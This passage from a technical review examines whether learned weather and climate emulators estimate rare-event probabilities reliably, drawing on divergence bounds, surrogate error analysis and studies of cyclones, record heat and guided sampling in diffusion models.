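The Rényi bound is very different for the two Gaussian models. For the model with standard deviation 1.1, the ratio of the true density to the model's is largest at the mean, where it equals 1.1, and falls towards zero in the tails. So no event can be more than 1.1 times as likely in reality as in the model, even though the model overstates the chance of exceeding 5 nearly tenfold.

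For the 0.9 model, the ratio grows without limit in the tails. The Gaussian formula in Atar and colleagues gives an infinite $D_a$ for orders above about 5.3, so the bound is available only at lower orders. At a threshold of 5, the tightest of these bounds is $6.1\times10^{-7}$, about twice the true probability and 44 times the model's estimate of $1.4\times10^{-8}$. The model underestimates the probability by a larger factor as the threshold rises, so no fixed multiple of $\hat{p}$ is an upper bound at every threshold.

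If an underestimate is worse than a false alarm, as it usually is with accidents, it makes sense to err towards a model with a wider distribution. But the extra randomness has to be in the right variables. Varying a pedestrian's speed more widely doesn't correct a camera surrogate that has no variable for glare. A wider model also assigns some of the extra probability to spurious events.

### Why ordinary data cannot supply the divergence

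The bound depends on $D_a(P\,\|\,Q)$, which is also unknown. The integral that defines this divergence gets most of its value from regions where the model's probability is far too low, and real data rarely come from those regions.

If an event has true probability $p = 10^{-6}$ and an otherwise perfect model gives it probability $10^{-12}$, the order-2 divergence is 0.69. If the model instead gives it $10^{-18}$, the divergence is 13.8. A record of 100,000 real paths will probably not contain the event, in which case the data give no reason to put either divergence above zero.

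More computation or a better statistical method does not remove the difficulty. In *On the Complexity of Estimating Renyi Divergences*, Skorski (2017) assumed that the model distribution is known exactly and that only the real one has to be learned from samples. Even then, for orders above 1, the number of samples needed grows without limit as the model's smallest probabilities shrink. *Variational Representations and Neural Network Estimation of Rényi Divergences* (2020) estimates these divergences with neural networks and names the sampling of rare events as one reason high-dimensional cases remain hard. It notes that rare-event samplers can help. They can when both distributions can be simulated, but we cannot run a splitting algorithm on the real atmosphere.

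Birrell and colleagues therefore treat the divergence as an assumption. One of their examples is a model of battery failure fitted to 124 recorded failure times, very few of them in the tails. They specify how far the true tail might plausibly depart from the fitted one, then calculate how much the failure rate could change. This stress test is helpful, but its reliability depends on how accurate their guess about the tail is.

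### One big jump or many small pushes

The error caused by a missing tail also depends on how the event happens. Huang, Lam and Liu (2024), in *Propagation of Input Tail Uncertainty in Rare-Event Estimation*, studied the probability that a sum of many independent random inputs exceeds a high level when the model of each input stops at the largest observed value. A world model that adds up random disturbances over many steps is a more complicated version of this problem.

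If the inputs have light tails, as normal inputs do, the sum gets high because many inputs are each a little larger than usual. For example, the probability that 100 standard normal inputs add up to more than 50 is $2.9\times10^{-7}$. When this happens, the inputs are on average only about half a standard deviation above their mean. The largest of 10,000 past inputs is usually about 3.9, and a model cut off at that value understates the probability by only about 3%.

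When inputs have heavy tails, a sum far above its average is usually due to one enormous input. Suppose an input exceeds $x$ with probability $x^{-3}$, for $x$ above 1. The sum of 100 such inputs averages 150, and it exceeds 614 with probability about $10^{-6}$, almost always because a single input was above 460. The largest of 10,000 recorded inputs will typically be near 22. A model that cannot generate inputs above that value would need more than twenty inputs near it in the same sum to exceed 614, so its probability estimate is effectively zero. Huang and colleagues prove that in this situation the error is as large as the probability itself.

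They also tried the bootstrap, which resamples the data to see how much an estimate varies. In heavy-tailed cases it vastly understated the uncertainty, even when the number of observations approached $1/p$. Fitting the tail with extreme value theory helped somewhat but could add its own bias. They could, however, identify the cases where the bootstrap would fail by estimating how heavy the tail was. The prospects are therefore much better for light-tailed disturbances that build up over many steps than for single shocks larger than any on record.

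### Accurate surrogates with the wrong failure probability

Engineers often fit a surrogate to a safety margin, a number that is negative when the system fails, and then count how often the surrogate goes below zero. Li and Xiu (2010), in *Evaluation of failure probability via surrogate models*, argued that this can go wrong "no matter how accurate the surrogate model is", and gave two counterexamples.

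In the first example, the true margin is exactly 0 for every input, so the system never fails. The surrogate margin is $-1/N$, so its error shrinks to zero at every input as $N$ grows. But the surrogate is always negative, so it gives a failure probability of 1 for every $N$.

In the second example, the input is uniformly distributed between −1 and 1. The true margin is −1 for negative inputs and 0 for positive ones. Failure means a margin below zero, so its probability is 1/2. Li and Xiu fit polynomials of increasing degree, and the mean squared error goes to zero. But a polynomial cannot reproduce the jump at 0, so it oscillates around the correct value. It falls below zero for about half of the positive inputs, which makes the estimated failure probability about 3/4.

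These examples prove that a small average error does not guarantee an accurate failure probability, and the first proves that even a small error at every input does not. They do not show that typical surrogates fail this badly, because in both examples at least half of all inputs lie exactly on the boundary between safe and failed, where the slightest error can change the classification. Most systems are not like this, although a controller that holds a reactor right at its permitted temperature would come close. Li and Xiu's remedy is to rerun the cases near the boundary in the original system.

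Wagner, Latz and colleagues (2020), in *Error analysis for probabilities of rare events with approximate models*, describe the favourable case, where the error in a failure probability shrinks along with the probability. They study failures that depend on the solution of a differential equation, which a computer solves approximately on a grid. They assume that the margin's error stays below the same small bound for every input, that inputs are not concentrated at the failure boundary, and that the failure region is convex. Under these and some further technical conditions, the error in the failure probability is at most a constant times the margin's error times an approximation of the failure probability. In the Gaussian example, a margin that is off by 0.01 changes the chance of exceeding 5 by only about 5% of its value.

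A learned world model rarely meets the first of those conditions. A finer grid reduces the error everywhere, but a surrogate trained on naturally occurring inputs fits well mainly near the most common values, as Minini and Wasem note in *A sampling method based on highest density regions* (2025). They instead spread the training points evenly over the region that holds most of the probability, which was at least as accurate for most combinations of surrogate and task. This requires running the system at chosen inputs, which an engineer cannot do with a weather record. If the margin is off by 0.01 where the data lie but by 1 near the threshold, the model's estimate of the chance of exceeding 5 may actually be the chance of exceeding 4, which is 110 times too high.

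## Are learned simulators in fact less reliable on extremes?

The bounds show that a learned model can look accurate and still be badly wrong in the tail, but they don't show how often this happens with real models. Weather is the best place to check, because many groups have trained models on the same public record and tested them on the same kinds of extremes. Their results conflict, partly because the tests measure two different abilities.

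Forecast skill is the ability to predict an extreme from the real state of the atmosphere some days earlier. Getting the frequency right means producing extremes as often as the real atmosphere does, when the model runs freely on its own output. A tail probability needs the right frequency. Let $h(x)$ be the chance that the event follows within, say, ten days of state $x$, and let $\pi(x)$ describe how often the system is in that state. The overall probability is

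$$\int h(x)\,\pi(x)\,dx$$

A forecast test takes $x$ from observations, so it tests the model's $h$ but not its $\pi$. Suppose a model predicts heatwaves perfectly once the stalled high-pressure system that causes them has formed, but forms such systems half as often as the real atmosphere. Forecasts that start with the system already in place will be accurate, but the model's heatwave probability will be half the true one.

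A sampler can avoid the problem with $\pi$ by starting from observed states, as Schreck and colleagues did with hurricanes. But the model still has to simulate the whole path from calm weather to the extreme. In the six-level splitting example, that path has six crossings, and a forecast that starts a day or two before the event may test only the last one or two. An archive of forecasts can be used to check whether events given a 20% chance happen 20% of the time, but not whether events given a one-in-a-million chance happen that often.

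The newest learned models now forecast record heat and the tracks of tropical cyclones better than the best physics-based ensemble. There is much less evidence on whether learned models correctly estimate how often extremes occur, and the favourable evidence concerns extremes that the training data contain.

### Taking the strong storms out of the training data

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, tested whether a model can learn about strong storms from weak ones. They used FourCastNet, an early AI weather model that takes little compute to train, and made two versions of the ERA5 record for 1979 to 2015. One version left out every sample in which sea-level pressure fell below 988 hectopascals anywhere in the tropics, which removed nearly all Category 3 to 5 cyclones and a quarter of the data. The other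 left out the same amount at random but kept the strong storms. They trained five networks on each version and tested them on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023, with 51 slightly different starting states per storm.

The networks trained on strong storms forecast these 20 fairly well, though a little too weak. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, almost all of their forecasts fell below 970 hectopascals, the study's threshold for Category 5. The networks trained without strong storms forecast that Lee would weaken at first, then strengthen slowly, and stay above 980 for all five days. When Sun and colleagues started them from a storm already deeper than 988, they forecast that it would weaken towards the range they had been trained on.

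This did not show up in the usual scores. All versions did about equally well on global weather, tropical weather, and Category 1 and 2 cyclones.

This test measures forecast skill, but it suggests how a sampler would behave in such a model. Because the model misses the route to lower pressures, a splitting run would cross the early pressure levels at reasonable rates and then stall near 988. The later fractions would be close to zero and $\hat{p}$ far too low. There was also a hint of spurious events. Across the 20 storms, a few forecasts from the networks trained without strong storms reached 970, but only because the simulation had become unstable and was about to blow up. A sampler that scores paths by low pressure would select and copy those runs.

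Sun and colleagues draw a similar conclusion for climate emulators, though they call it speculative. If an emulator cannot learn the strongest events from weaker ones, the length of its training record will limit how accurately it can estimate return periods, however many years it simulates.

### When the extreme has happened somewhere else

Sun and colleagues also trained networks on data that lacked strong cyclones in only one ocean basin, and these did much better. The networks trained without strong western Pacific storms intensified all the Category 5 storms there, and matched the fully trained networks on 3 of 13. The researchers call this translocation, meaning that a model can handle an extreme that is new in one place because its training data included something similar elsewhere. The events have to be physically similar. The data without strong tropical cyclones still contained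 many mid-latitude storms with equally low pressure, but these have a different relation between wind and pressure, and they did not help.

The best-known case is the rain that flooded Dubai in April 2024. *Unprecedented rainfall in the United Arab Emirates* (Magnusson, Hewson and Chevallier) reports that 144 mm fell at Dubai Airport, about a year and a half's worth. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) examined the forecasts in *Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation*. In ERA5, rainfall averaged over a box 100 km across peaked at 60 mm in 12 hours, and the highest value for that box in the training years was 33 mm. The AI model GraphCast forecast 55 mm five days ahead.

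This may not be extrapolation, because the training data held many storms of the same type elsewhere in the northern hemisphere, with as much as 126 mm of rain in 12 hours. When the researchers traced GraphCast's rainfall prediction for Dubai back to its inputs, they found that a single six-hour step drew on conditions from the eastern Atlantic to the eastern Pacific. GraphCast could therefore have learned from distant storms, although this does not prove that it did. A conference abstract, Sun (2026), *人工智能如何学会预报区域性"灰天鹅"极端天气?* ("How does AI learn to forecast regional 'grey swan' extreme weather?"), provides more direct evidence. GraphCast's Dubai forecast became substantially worse after further training on data that capped the rain in similar storms outside Dubai.

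A learned model can underpredict such storms even when their rainfall lies within the range of its training data. For the five heaviest storms of this type from 2020 to 2023, Sun and colleagues found that GraphCast's five-day forecasts peaked at 30 to 60 mm, while the actual peaks were about 90 to 100 mm. Smoothing may be part of the cause. Neural networks tend to learn broad patterns before fine detail, and training that penalises squared error discourages sharp peaks that might land in slightly the wrong place. A second model, FuXi, forecast only about 25 mm for Dubai at five days but 44 mm at one day. This suggests that rarity was not the main obstacle, since it should have made the one-day forecast fail too.

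Translocation helps rare-event sampling because it extends a global model's support well beyond the local record. A flood that is new to one city may be ordinary elsewhere. But a model that can produce such a storm over Dubai may not produce it at the right rate, and translocation doesn't help with events that have never happened anywhere.

Some evidence suggests that generative models can go beyond the extremes in their training data. *StormGen*, the rainfall generator in *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026), was trained on data that excluded the 96 most extreme storm windows, including Hurricane Harvey. It then generated 32 versions of each withheld storm, many of which fell in the excluded range of duration and intensity. However, the researchers gave it each storm's initial rainfall and an instruction to generate from an extreme-storm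 regime, so the result doesn't show how often it would generate such storms unprompted.

### Record heat, cold and wind

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, studied events naturally absent from earlier data, whereas Sun and colleagues created their gap on purpose. For each grid point and calendar month, they took the record from ERA5 for 1979 to 2017 and counted every later value that broke it. In 2020 they counted 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, though one heatwave can set records at many neighbouring points. They compared three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, with HRES, the single high-resolution physics-based forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF).

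The AI models were mostly more accurate than HRES across all weather, but HRES was more accurate on records at almost every lead time. The AI models forecast too few records and underestimated how extreme they were, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the record was broken. The results for 2018 were the same. *Weather Emulators at the Frontier of Heat Extremes Predictability* (2026) similarly reports that, at 10 to 15 days, AI emulators beat ECMWF's model on several standard scores but generally caught fewer heat extremes, largely because their output was too smooth.

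Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, object that this comparison is unfair. Training on squared error teaches a model to forecast the average of the possible outcomes, while HRES gives one of them. Suppose tomorrow's temperature is normally distributed around 38°C with a standard deviation of 2, and the record is 40. A perfect forecast of the average is 38, which is below the record, although there is a 16% chance of breaking it. On days that break the record, the temperature averages about 41, so the forecast looks 3 degrees too cold. If we keep only the days above 42, it looks 4.7 degrees too cold. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, point out that the growing errors would therefore appear even in a model with no trouble extrapolating.

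The argument explains why the AI forecasts fell short, but it does not fully explain why HRES came closer. A single run drawn at random from the same distribution would also average 38 on the record days, since the draw is independent of the weather that follows. HRES must have had some other advantage on those days, such as better information or a tendency to forecast extremes more often.

*Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found evidence of the second. The record study's lead author is one of its co-authors. The team scored three AI models and HRES on the same records from 2022 in several ways. HRES tended to come first when they counted only cases where a record was broken, but this method ignores false alarms and so rewards a model for forecasting extremes too often. When they also penalised false alarms, the AI models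 generally came first. Most of the AI models' penalty came from records they missed, while most of HRES's came from forecasting records that didn't happen.

Any choice of score favours some models over others. One of the scores on which the AI models did better penalises a false alarm three times as heavily as an equally large miss, which helps a model that rarely forecasts extremes. Zhang and colleagues had also checked the occasions when the forecast, rather than the observation, exceeded the record, and HRES still led. Van Velthoven and colleagues re-examined the 2020 forecasts and found that changing only the dataset used as the truth could reverse the ranking.

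The most useful result for tail probabilities in Biegert and colleagues is that the models differed mainly in calibration, that is, in whether they forecast records as often as records occurred. They differed little in how well they distinguished likely records from unlikely ones. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, an earlier paper by Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026), corrected every model's calibration in the same way before scoring, and found that GraphCast and FuXi then gave the most informative forecasts of extremes in most settings. A weather service can make such corrections because it has thousands of past forecasts to compare with what happened. No such correction is possible for an event absent from the historical record, so calibration error would distort the estimate of its probability.

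### Ensembles against ensembles

A model that forecasts only the average is a poor basis for sampling, but several learned models can now produce many possible futures from one starting state. Wessel and colleagues compared two of them, WeatherGen and WeatherNext 2, with ECMWF's IFS ensemble on heat over land in 2022. They also included the IFS with a standard statistical correction. The table gives their results for record heat. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't.

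| Forecast | Improvement in Brier score over the IFS, 3 days ahead | Records observed ÷ records forecast, 3 days ahead | Records hotter than every ensemble member, range over lead times |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFS ensemble | – | 1.48 | 39–45% |
| IFS, corrected | 14% | 0.72 | 9–16% |
| WeatherGen | 21% | about 0.95 | 11–21% |
| WeatherNext 2 | 24% | 0.97 | 9–17% |

The physics-based ensemble predicted too few records, and after correction it predicted too many. The two learned models were close to the right number, which weakens any general claim that learned models fail on unprecedented values.

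Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four AI ensembles on the same year, with lead times of two to ten days. They measured the margin by which each value exceeded the old record, in units of local year-to-year variation. Against ERA5, the AI models beat the IFS on heat and cold at almost every margin, and their advantage on heat grew with the margin. Their advantage on wind shrank at larger margins and longer lead times. They found that the IFS too often forecast heat that broke records by a large margin, whereas Wessel and colleagues found that it forecast heat records too rarely. The two groups used different reference data and defined records differently, which may account for the disagreement. If the direction of a bias is this hard to settle with thousands of events, it will be much harder to settle for events that occur once or never.

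The ratio of 0.97 is closer to a test of frequency than any result in the studies of single forecasts. But it comes from forecasts that started from real states at most five days earlier, and the events are not very rare. In a stable climate, a given July has a 1-in-44 chance of beating the previous 43, and warming makes hot records more common. Many of the records are also unprecedented only locally. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (2026), a review, notes that an event without precedent at one location may have precedents in a global model's training data.

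The results for tropical cyclones are mixed. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, tested three AI ensembles on 178 storms. FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, forecast the storm's position better than the IFS for about 90% of the 41 storms they could compare in 2025. But its peak winds were too weak, while those of the IFS stayed within 10% of the reference. FGN was trained mostly on ERA5, which understates cyclone winds, and later training on sharper data did not remove the bias. A sampler that uses FGN to estimate how often winds exceed some damaging speed would inherit this bias.

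Chalumeau and colleagues selected storms that had reached hurricane strength and started each forecast around the storm's first report. They point out that judging the probability of cyclone formation would also require cases in which no cyclone formed. A model that turned every tropical disturbance into a hurricane could do well on their test but would be useless for estimating how often hurricanes form.

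### Extremes in free simulation

In *Extreme events and statistics in an AI emulator*, Kwa, Perkins and colleagues (2026) measured directly how often an emulator produces extremes. Their emulator, HiRO-ACEv2, imitates X-SHiELD, a physics-based model that simulates the whole atmosphere on a 3 km grid, using less than a three-hundredth of the computing. One network advances the weather on a 100 km grid, and a diffusion model adds the fine detail. They ran the emulator for a simulated decade and compared its distributions of rain and wind with X-SHiELD's. The distributions agreed closely out to the 99.9999th percentile, the value that one reading in a million exceeds. The intensities of the emulator's tropical cyclones also broadly followed the reference distribution.

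This is the best evidence that a learned model can get the frequency of extremes right, and it shows that free-running emulators don't necessarily lose their tails. But the test counts readings at individual grid points, and one-in-a-million readings are far more common than one-in-a-million events. The fine grid has 66 million points, so about 66 of them exceed the 99.9999th percentile in an average snapshot of the globe. The emulator was trained on nine years of the X-SHiELD run, at four snapshots a day, which would contain several hundred thousand such readings. They cluster in a much smaller number of storms, but that still gave the model plenty of examples. Kwa and colleagues also compared the emulator with the same simulation that supplied its training data. Their result shows that it reproduces the tail present in that data, but is little evidence about storms that X-SHiELD would produce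 once in a thousand years.

A version with a single denoising network could not reproduce the full strength of the most extreme winds, so the team split the task between two. They also had to change how they added noise during training before the model got the heaviest rain right.

Matching the distribution of daily temperatures may not be enough either. Gan Zhang (2026), in *AI Climate Emulators Reproduce Their Parents' Temperature Extremes but Lose Land Memory*, examined three emulators from the same family. They largely reproduced the temperature extremes of their training data, including its biases. But in summer, the correlation between one day's land temperature and a later day's fell below 0.1 within 8 days, compared with 11 or 12 in the training data. A model with this fault could produce the right number of hot days but too few long heatwaves, because the probability of a three-week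 heatwave depends on how hot days follow one another. A histogram of daily temperatures would not show the error.

Good forecasts do not guarantee realistic behaviour over time. In physics-based models, tiny differences between two starting states grow by orders of magnitude within a day or two, which is the butterfly effect. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, found that accurate AI models lack this rapid growth. They ran the four published versions of Pangu-Weather, which differ in time step. The 24-hour version gave skilful forecasts for 9.3 days and showed no butterfly effect. The one-hour version came much closer to the growth seen in physics-based models, but its forecasts were skilful for only 2.0 days. Nobody has shown that the missing growth distorts tail probabilities, but choosing an emulator for sampling by its forecast scores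 could favour the less faithful one.

Sun and colleagues propose testing whether an emulator produces events rarer than any in its training data at the right frequency. They would run it for far longer than its training record and compare its extremes with a trustworthy reference at least several hundred years long. ERA5 is much too short, so the reference has to come from a physics-based climate model, and the test can then show only whether the emulator matches that model. They add that the simulated extremes must also be checked for physical consistency, because an emulator could match the return periods with physically impossible storms. A rare-event sampler greatly reduces the computation needed for such a comparison, and one heat-wave experiment has already run a sampler directly in an emulator.

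## What happened when rare weather was sampled in learned models?

Testing an emulator's probabilities for rare events requires a long, trustworthy record of the system it imitates. Of four groups that have used a learned model to estimate how often rare weather occurs, only one had such a record far into the tail. The other three each ran a sampler inside their emulator and got nearly the same answer as from plain simulation in that emulator. The group with the record found that its emulator's probabilities were wrong, but the emulator was still very useful for choosing which runs of a physics-based model to continue.

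### Hurricanes in SDL-WXFormer

Schreck and colleagues estimated how often the emulated Atlantic produces a hurricane from a given state of the atmosphere. They took 98 starting states from ERA5, one every twelve hours from 21 August to 8 October 2022, a year they had kept out of the training data. For each state they estimated a rate:

$$k = \Phi \times P_1 P_2 P_3 P_4$$

$\Phi$ is the number of times per simulated day that a disturbance deepens past 1000 hectopascals, and the four probabilities are the chances of crossing the later levels in turn (987.2, 984.7, 981.2 and 975 hectopascals). The team collected 2,000 crossings at each level. They had used trial runs to place the levels, aiming for a success rate near 37% at each, which in theory minimizes the variance.

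The rates ranged from $2.6\times10^{-5}$ per day in quiet October conditions to $1.7\times10^{-2}$ per day around 9 September. If those rates held for 15 days, the chance of a hurricane would be about 0.04% from the quietest state and 22% from the busiest. Plain simulation would have needed 3 to 140 times as much computing for the same precision (geometric mean 14), with the largest savings in the quietest conditions.

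The team looked more closely at three starting states, from about one day before Earl became a tropical storm, two days before Ian did and five days before Fiona did.

| Starting state | $\Phi$ per day | $P_1$ | $P_2$ | $P_3$ | $P_4$ | Rate per day, splitting | Rate per day, plain count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before Earl, 2 September | 0.084 | 0.26 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.36 | $3.1\times10^{-3}$ | $3.6\times10^{-3}$ |
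| Before Fiona, 9 September | 0.100 | 0.73 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.28 | $1.7\times10^{-2}$ | $1.4\times10^{-2}$ |
| Before Ian, 22 September | 0.125 | 0.66 | 0.89 | 0.30 | 0.10 | $2.3\times10^{-3}$ | $2.0\times10^{-3}$ |

The separate factors show where storms stop intensifying. In the state before Earl, only about a quarter of the disturbances that reached 1000 hectopascals went on to reach 987.2. In the state before Ian, storms passed the early levels easily, but only a tenth of those at 981.2 reached 975. Schreck and colleagues point out that the real Ian was still organising over the Caribbean at that stage and met better conditions in the Gulf of Mexico only after 25 September. That is consistent with the low probability, but one storm is not enough to determine whether 0.10 should have been 0.05 or 0.20.

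The last column of the table comes from the team's main check, which compares the splitting rate with a plain estimate. The plain estimate comes from counting the disturbances that reached 975 on their own while the team was collecting crossings of the first level. Across the 98 states, the splitting rate divided by the plain rate averaged 1.03, with a standard deviation of 0.15 and a range from 0.71 to 1.52. Schreck and colleagues attribute the scatter to chance in the plain counts. Their rates imply plain counts of about 270 hurricanes for the Fiona state and about 33 for the Ian state. The quietest states can only have had a handful, so the check is weakest where hurricanes are rarest.

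The team says the agreement confirms that they multiplied the right fractions together, but does not verify the rates against the observed climate or guarantee that they are unbiased for the real atmosphere. It also does not test the assumption that the variables in the emulator's state are enough to determine the chances of what happens next. The emulator satisfies this assumption by construction, but the real atmosphere also depends on an ocean that the emulator holds fixed.

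Schreck and colleagues compared the emulator with one other model by tracking storms in ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, which has 50 forecasts from each of the same 98 dates. In both models, the hardest step on the way to 975 hectopascals was from 1000 to 987.2, which suggests that this bottleneck is not peculiar to the emulator. A storm at any given level was more likely to reach 975 in the emulator. However, the comparison cannot show which model has the better rate, because the archived ensemble has a coarser grid, which smooths out the lowest pressures, and the team screened its storms differently.

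### What the storm screen removed

Whether a storm counts as a hurricane in this experiment depends heavily on the screen against terrain artefacts and non-tropical storms. The screen tests for a warm core in the lower and upper atmosphere, which tropical cyclones have. It rejected about 30% of candidates at 987.2 hectopascals, 20% at 984.7 and 27% at 981.2. At 975 hectopascals it rejected 43%, and up to 93% in the quietest conditions.

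The true share of spurious events among the candidates could be well below the 43% that were rejected, because the screen is also meant to reject tropical cyclones that have turned into mid-latitude storms. Cyclones that drift towards the pole often do this while they are still deep, as Earl and Fiona did in 2022, and Schreck and colleagues think that most of the rejections in quiet conditions were of this type. Some artefacts may also have passed the screen, and their share among the accepted hurricanes is unknown. The team set the thresholds by looking at a sample of tracks, chose to keep ambiguous cases, and describes the thresholds as engineering choices.

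The result depends heavily on such choices, as an earlier attempt shows. The team first ran the full experiment with 965 hectopascals as the final level. A disproportionate number of the storms that reached it were north of 40°N, many of them had deepened by mid-latitude processes, and the screen did not reliably distinguish borderline cases. The locations did not match where Atlantic hurricanes form. The team therefore moved the final level to 975 hectopascals, which raised the rates roughly tenfold.

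Splitting would also have returned a rate and a standard error at 965, but the rate would have included many storms of the wrong kind. The researchers noticed this because they checked where the storms were and knew where they should be. The event at 975 is also well represented in the 43 years of training data, so the experiment provides little evidence about how the emulator behaves beyond that record.

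### Cyclones near Miami in cBottle

cBottle, short for Climate in a Bottle, has no time steps. It is a diffusion model that turns random noise into a complete map of the global atmosphere, given the date, the time of day and the sea-surface temperatures. The event is therefore a feature of a single map. Manshausen, Brenowitz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards accurate extreme event likelihoods from diffusion model climate emulators*, estimated how often a September map has a tropical cyclone in the grid cell that contains Miami.

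They made cyclones more common by guidance. cBottle includes a classifier, which takes a partly denoised map and gives the probability of a cyclone at each location. From the classifier one can calculate which small changes to the map would raise that probability at Miami. Guidance adds a push in that direction while the model is removing the noise. To correct for the push, each finished map $x$ gets a weight, which the paper calls the odds ratio:

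$$o(x) = \frac{p_{\text{unguided}}(x)}{p_{\text{guided}}(x)}$$

This is the same ratio $f/g$ as in ordinary importance sampling. What makes it hard to calculate is that a diffusion model has no formula for either density. Manshausen and colleagues get each one by running the denoising in reverse, from the finished map $x_0$ back to the noise $x_T$:

$$\log p(x_0) = \log p(x_T) + \int_0^T \nabla\cdot v \, dt$$

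The noise is Gaussian, so its density is easy to compute. The integral corrects for how much the flow $v$ stretches or squeezes the space around the map. Doing this calculation for every map both with and without the push, then subtracting, gives the logarithm of the map's weight. An error of 1 in that logarithm changes the weight by a factor of 2.7.

With strong guidance, nearly every map had a cyclone, but the weights became unstable. Similar maps got very different weights, and some maps were estimated to be far more likely without guidance than with it, which should be rare for maps that guidance produced. The team therefore cut the strength to a tenth and applied guidance only within a narrow band of noise levels, which in practice meant a single denoising step.

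Applying guidance throughout the denoising instead gave an estimated cyclone probability of 1.33. With weaker guidance the estimate was 0.001, whereas plain sampling gave 0.017. In both guided estimates, a single map out of 704 dominated the total. A probability of 1.33 is obviously wrong, but 0.001 looks reasonable, and only the comparison with plain sampling showed that it was about 17 times too low.

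The main experiment used 4,677 guided and 4,677 unguided maps generated for the Septembers of 1980 to 2018. The strictest definition of a cyclone required the classifier to give a probability above 98%. Six unguided maps met it, which gave an estimate with a relative uncertainty of 41%. Thirty-eight guided maps met it, but the weighted estimate still had a relative uncertainty of 34%. With equal weights, 38 detections would have given about 16%. About nine equally weighted detections would give an uncertainty of 34%, so the uneven weights removed most of the benefit of the extra detections.

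A guided map and its weight also took 33 times as long to compute as a plain map, mostly because of the two reverse passes. Plain sampling would need only about 1.45 times as many maps to reduce the uncertainty from 41% to 34%. Manshausen and colleagues compare the 33-fold increase in computing time with the 2.25 times as many plain maps needed to cut the uncertainty by a third. They expect the method to do better for rarer events, because the uncertainty of plain counting grows faster than that of guided sampling as events become rarer. The strictest event here was not especially rare, occurring in about one map in 800.

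### The same sampler in two versions of the model

Manshausen and colleagues compared their estimates with the historical record twice. In the first version of the paper, they used the network's published parameters. The guided and plain estimates agreed with each other, but both were lower than the frequency in ERA5, and the gap grew with stricter definitions of a cyclone. In the public peer review of *Towards accurate extreme event likelihoods from diffusion model climate emulators* (2026), the referee Karandeep Singh objected that the method cannot be more accurate than the emulator it relies on.

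For the revised version, the team switched to parameters averaged over training. The model then produced more cyclones, and the guided estimate, the plain estimate and ERA5 agreed at every threshold. The improvement came from changing the model, since the sampler had estimated the model's behavior correctly both times. The guided and plain estimates had also agreed in the earlier version, so comparing them without ERA5 would not have revealed that version's error.

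The agreement with ERA5 is encouraging but loose. Only five ERA5 maps met the strictest definition, and because the maps are six hours apart, several of the five may show the same storm. A twofold error in the model would therefore be hard to detect. Strong winds near Miami also remained less frequent in cBottle than in ERA5, and the averaged parameters did not correct this.

The same classifier steered the model and defined the event, so guidance could have produced maps that raised the classifier's output without containing a cyclone. The revised paper tests this with an independent storm tracker, which confirmed all 38 guided detections at the strictest threshold. At a threshold of 50%, it confirmed 93% of the guided detections, 89% of the unguided ones and 98.5% of those in ERA5. The tracker confirmed the model's storms a little less often than real ones, but guidance did not lower the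 rate.

### Why a map's density is a poor measure of its rarity

Manshausen and colleagues tested whether a model's density for a map could show how improbable an observed extreme was, without any sampling. Their test case was the Antarctic heatwave of March 2022, when temperatures reached 39°C above normal. They trained a smaller diffusion model on cBottle's surface temperatures south of 65°S, then used it to calculate the density of real ERA5 maps. The heatwave's density was typical for the time of year. Across the whole record, density did not fall as temperatures became more extreme.

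Manshausen and colleagues report this as a largely negative result. One reason to expect this is that a density describes one exact map, while the probability of an event comes from adding up the density over all the maps in which the event occurs. A map's density depends on every detail in it, not only the regional average temperature. Summer maps had the highest densities, probably because summer weather varies less and so is easier to predict in detail. For a heatwave, the density was higher with the sea 2°C warmer than with it 2°C colder, as expected. But this response was weak, and they do not present it as a working method for attributing extremes to climate change.

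### A faster sampler for a climate emulator

Subedi and colleagues have since removed much of the computation with a sampler that calculates the weights while it generates the maps, so it needs no reverse passes. On their two-dimensional test problem, it had less scatter than the cBottle method, which used 3.5 times as many network evaluations for the same number of samples. They also found that the cBottle method had a larger bias from taking finite steps.

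They then applied the sampler to an emulator that produces monthly averages and was trained on output from MPI-ESM1-2-LR, a physics-based climate model. The event was a very hot and very dry July in the Pacific Northwest.

| Probability in the emulator | Sampler's estimate ÷ that probability | Speed-up over plain sampling |
|---|---|---|
| $3.1\times10^{-3}$ | 0.97 | 9 times |
| $2.1\times10^{-4}$ | 0.99 | 47 times |
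| $1.4\times10^{-5}$ | 1.04 | 1,413 times |

The reference probabilities come from about ten million plain samples of the same emulator. At the rarest level, extreme heat and extreme dryness coincided about 1,400 times as often as they would if they were independent. This figure is accurate for the emulator, but the study did not test whether it also holds in the climate model that supplied the training data. Testing that would require a very long simulation, since only about one July in 72,000 should be this hot and dry.

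### Heatwaves in PlaSim and in its emulator

*AI-boosted rare event sampling to characterize extreme weather*, by Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues, includes a reference value for $p$. The team replaced the real atmosphere with PlaSim, a simplified climate model that needs little enough computation to run 50,000 times. Each run started on 2 July from almost the same state. The event was an unusually high average temperature over the week starting on 1 August, in either France or the US Midwest. The team counted heatwaves in the 50,000 runs to get $p$, so we can compare $\hat{p}$ with it.

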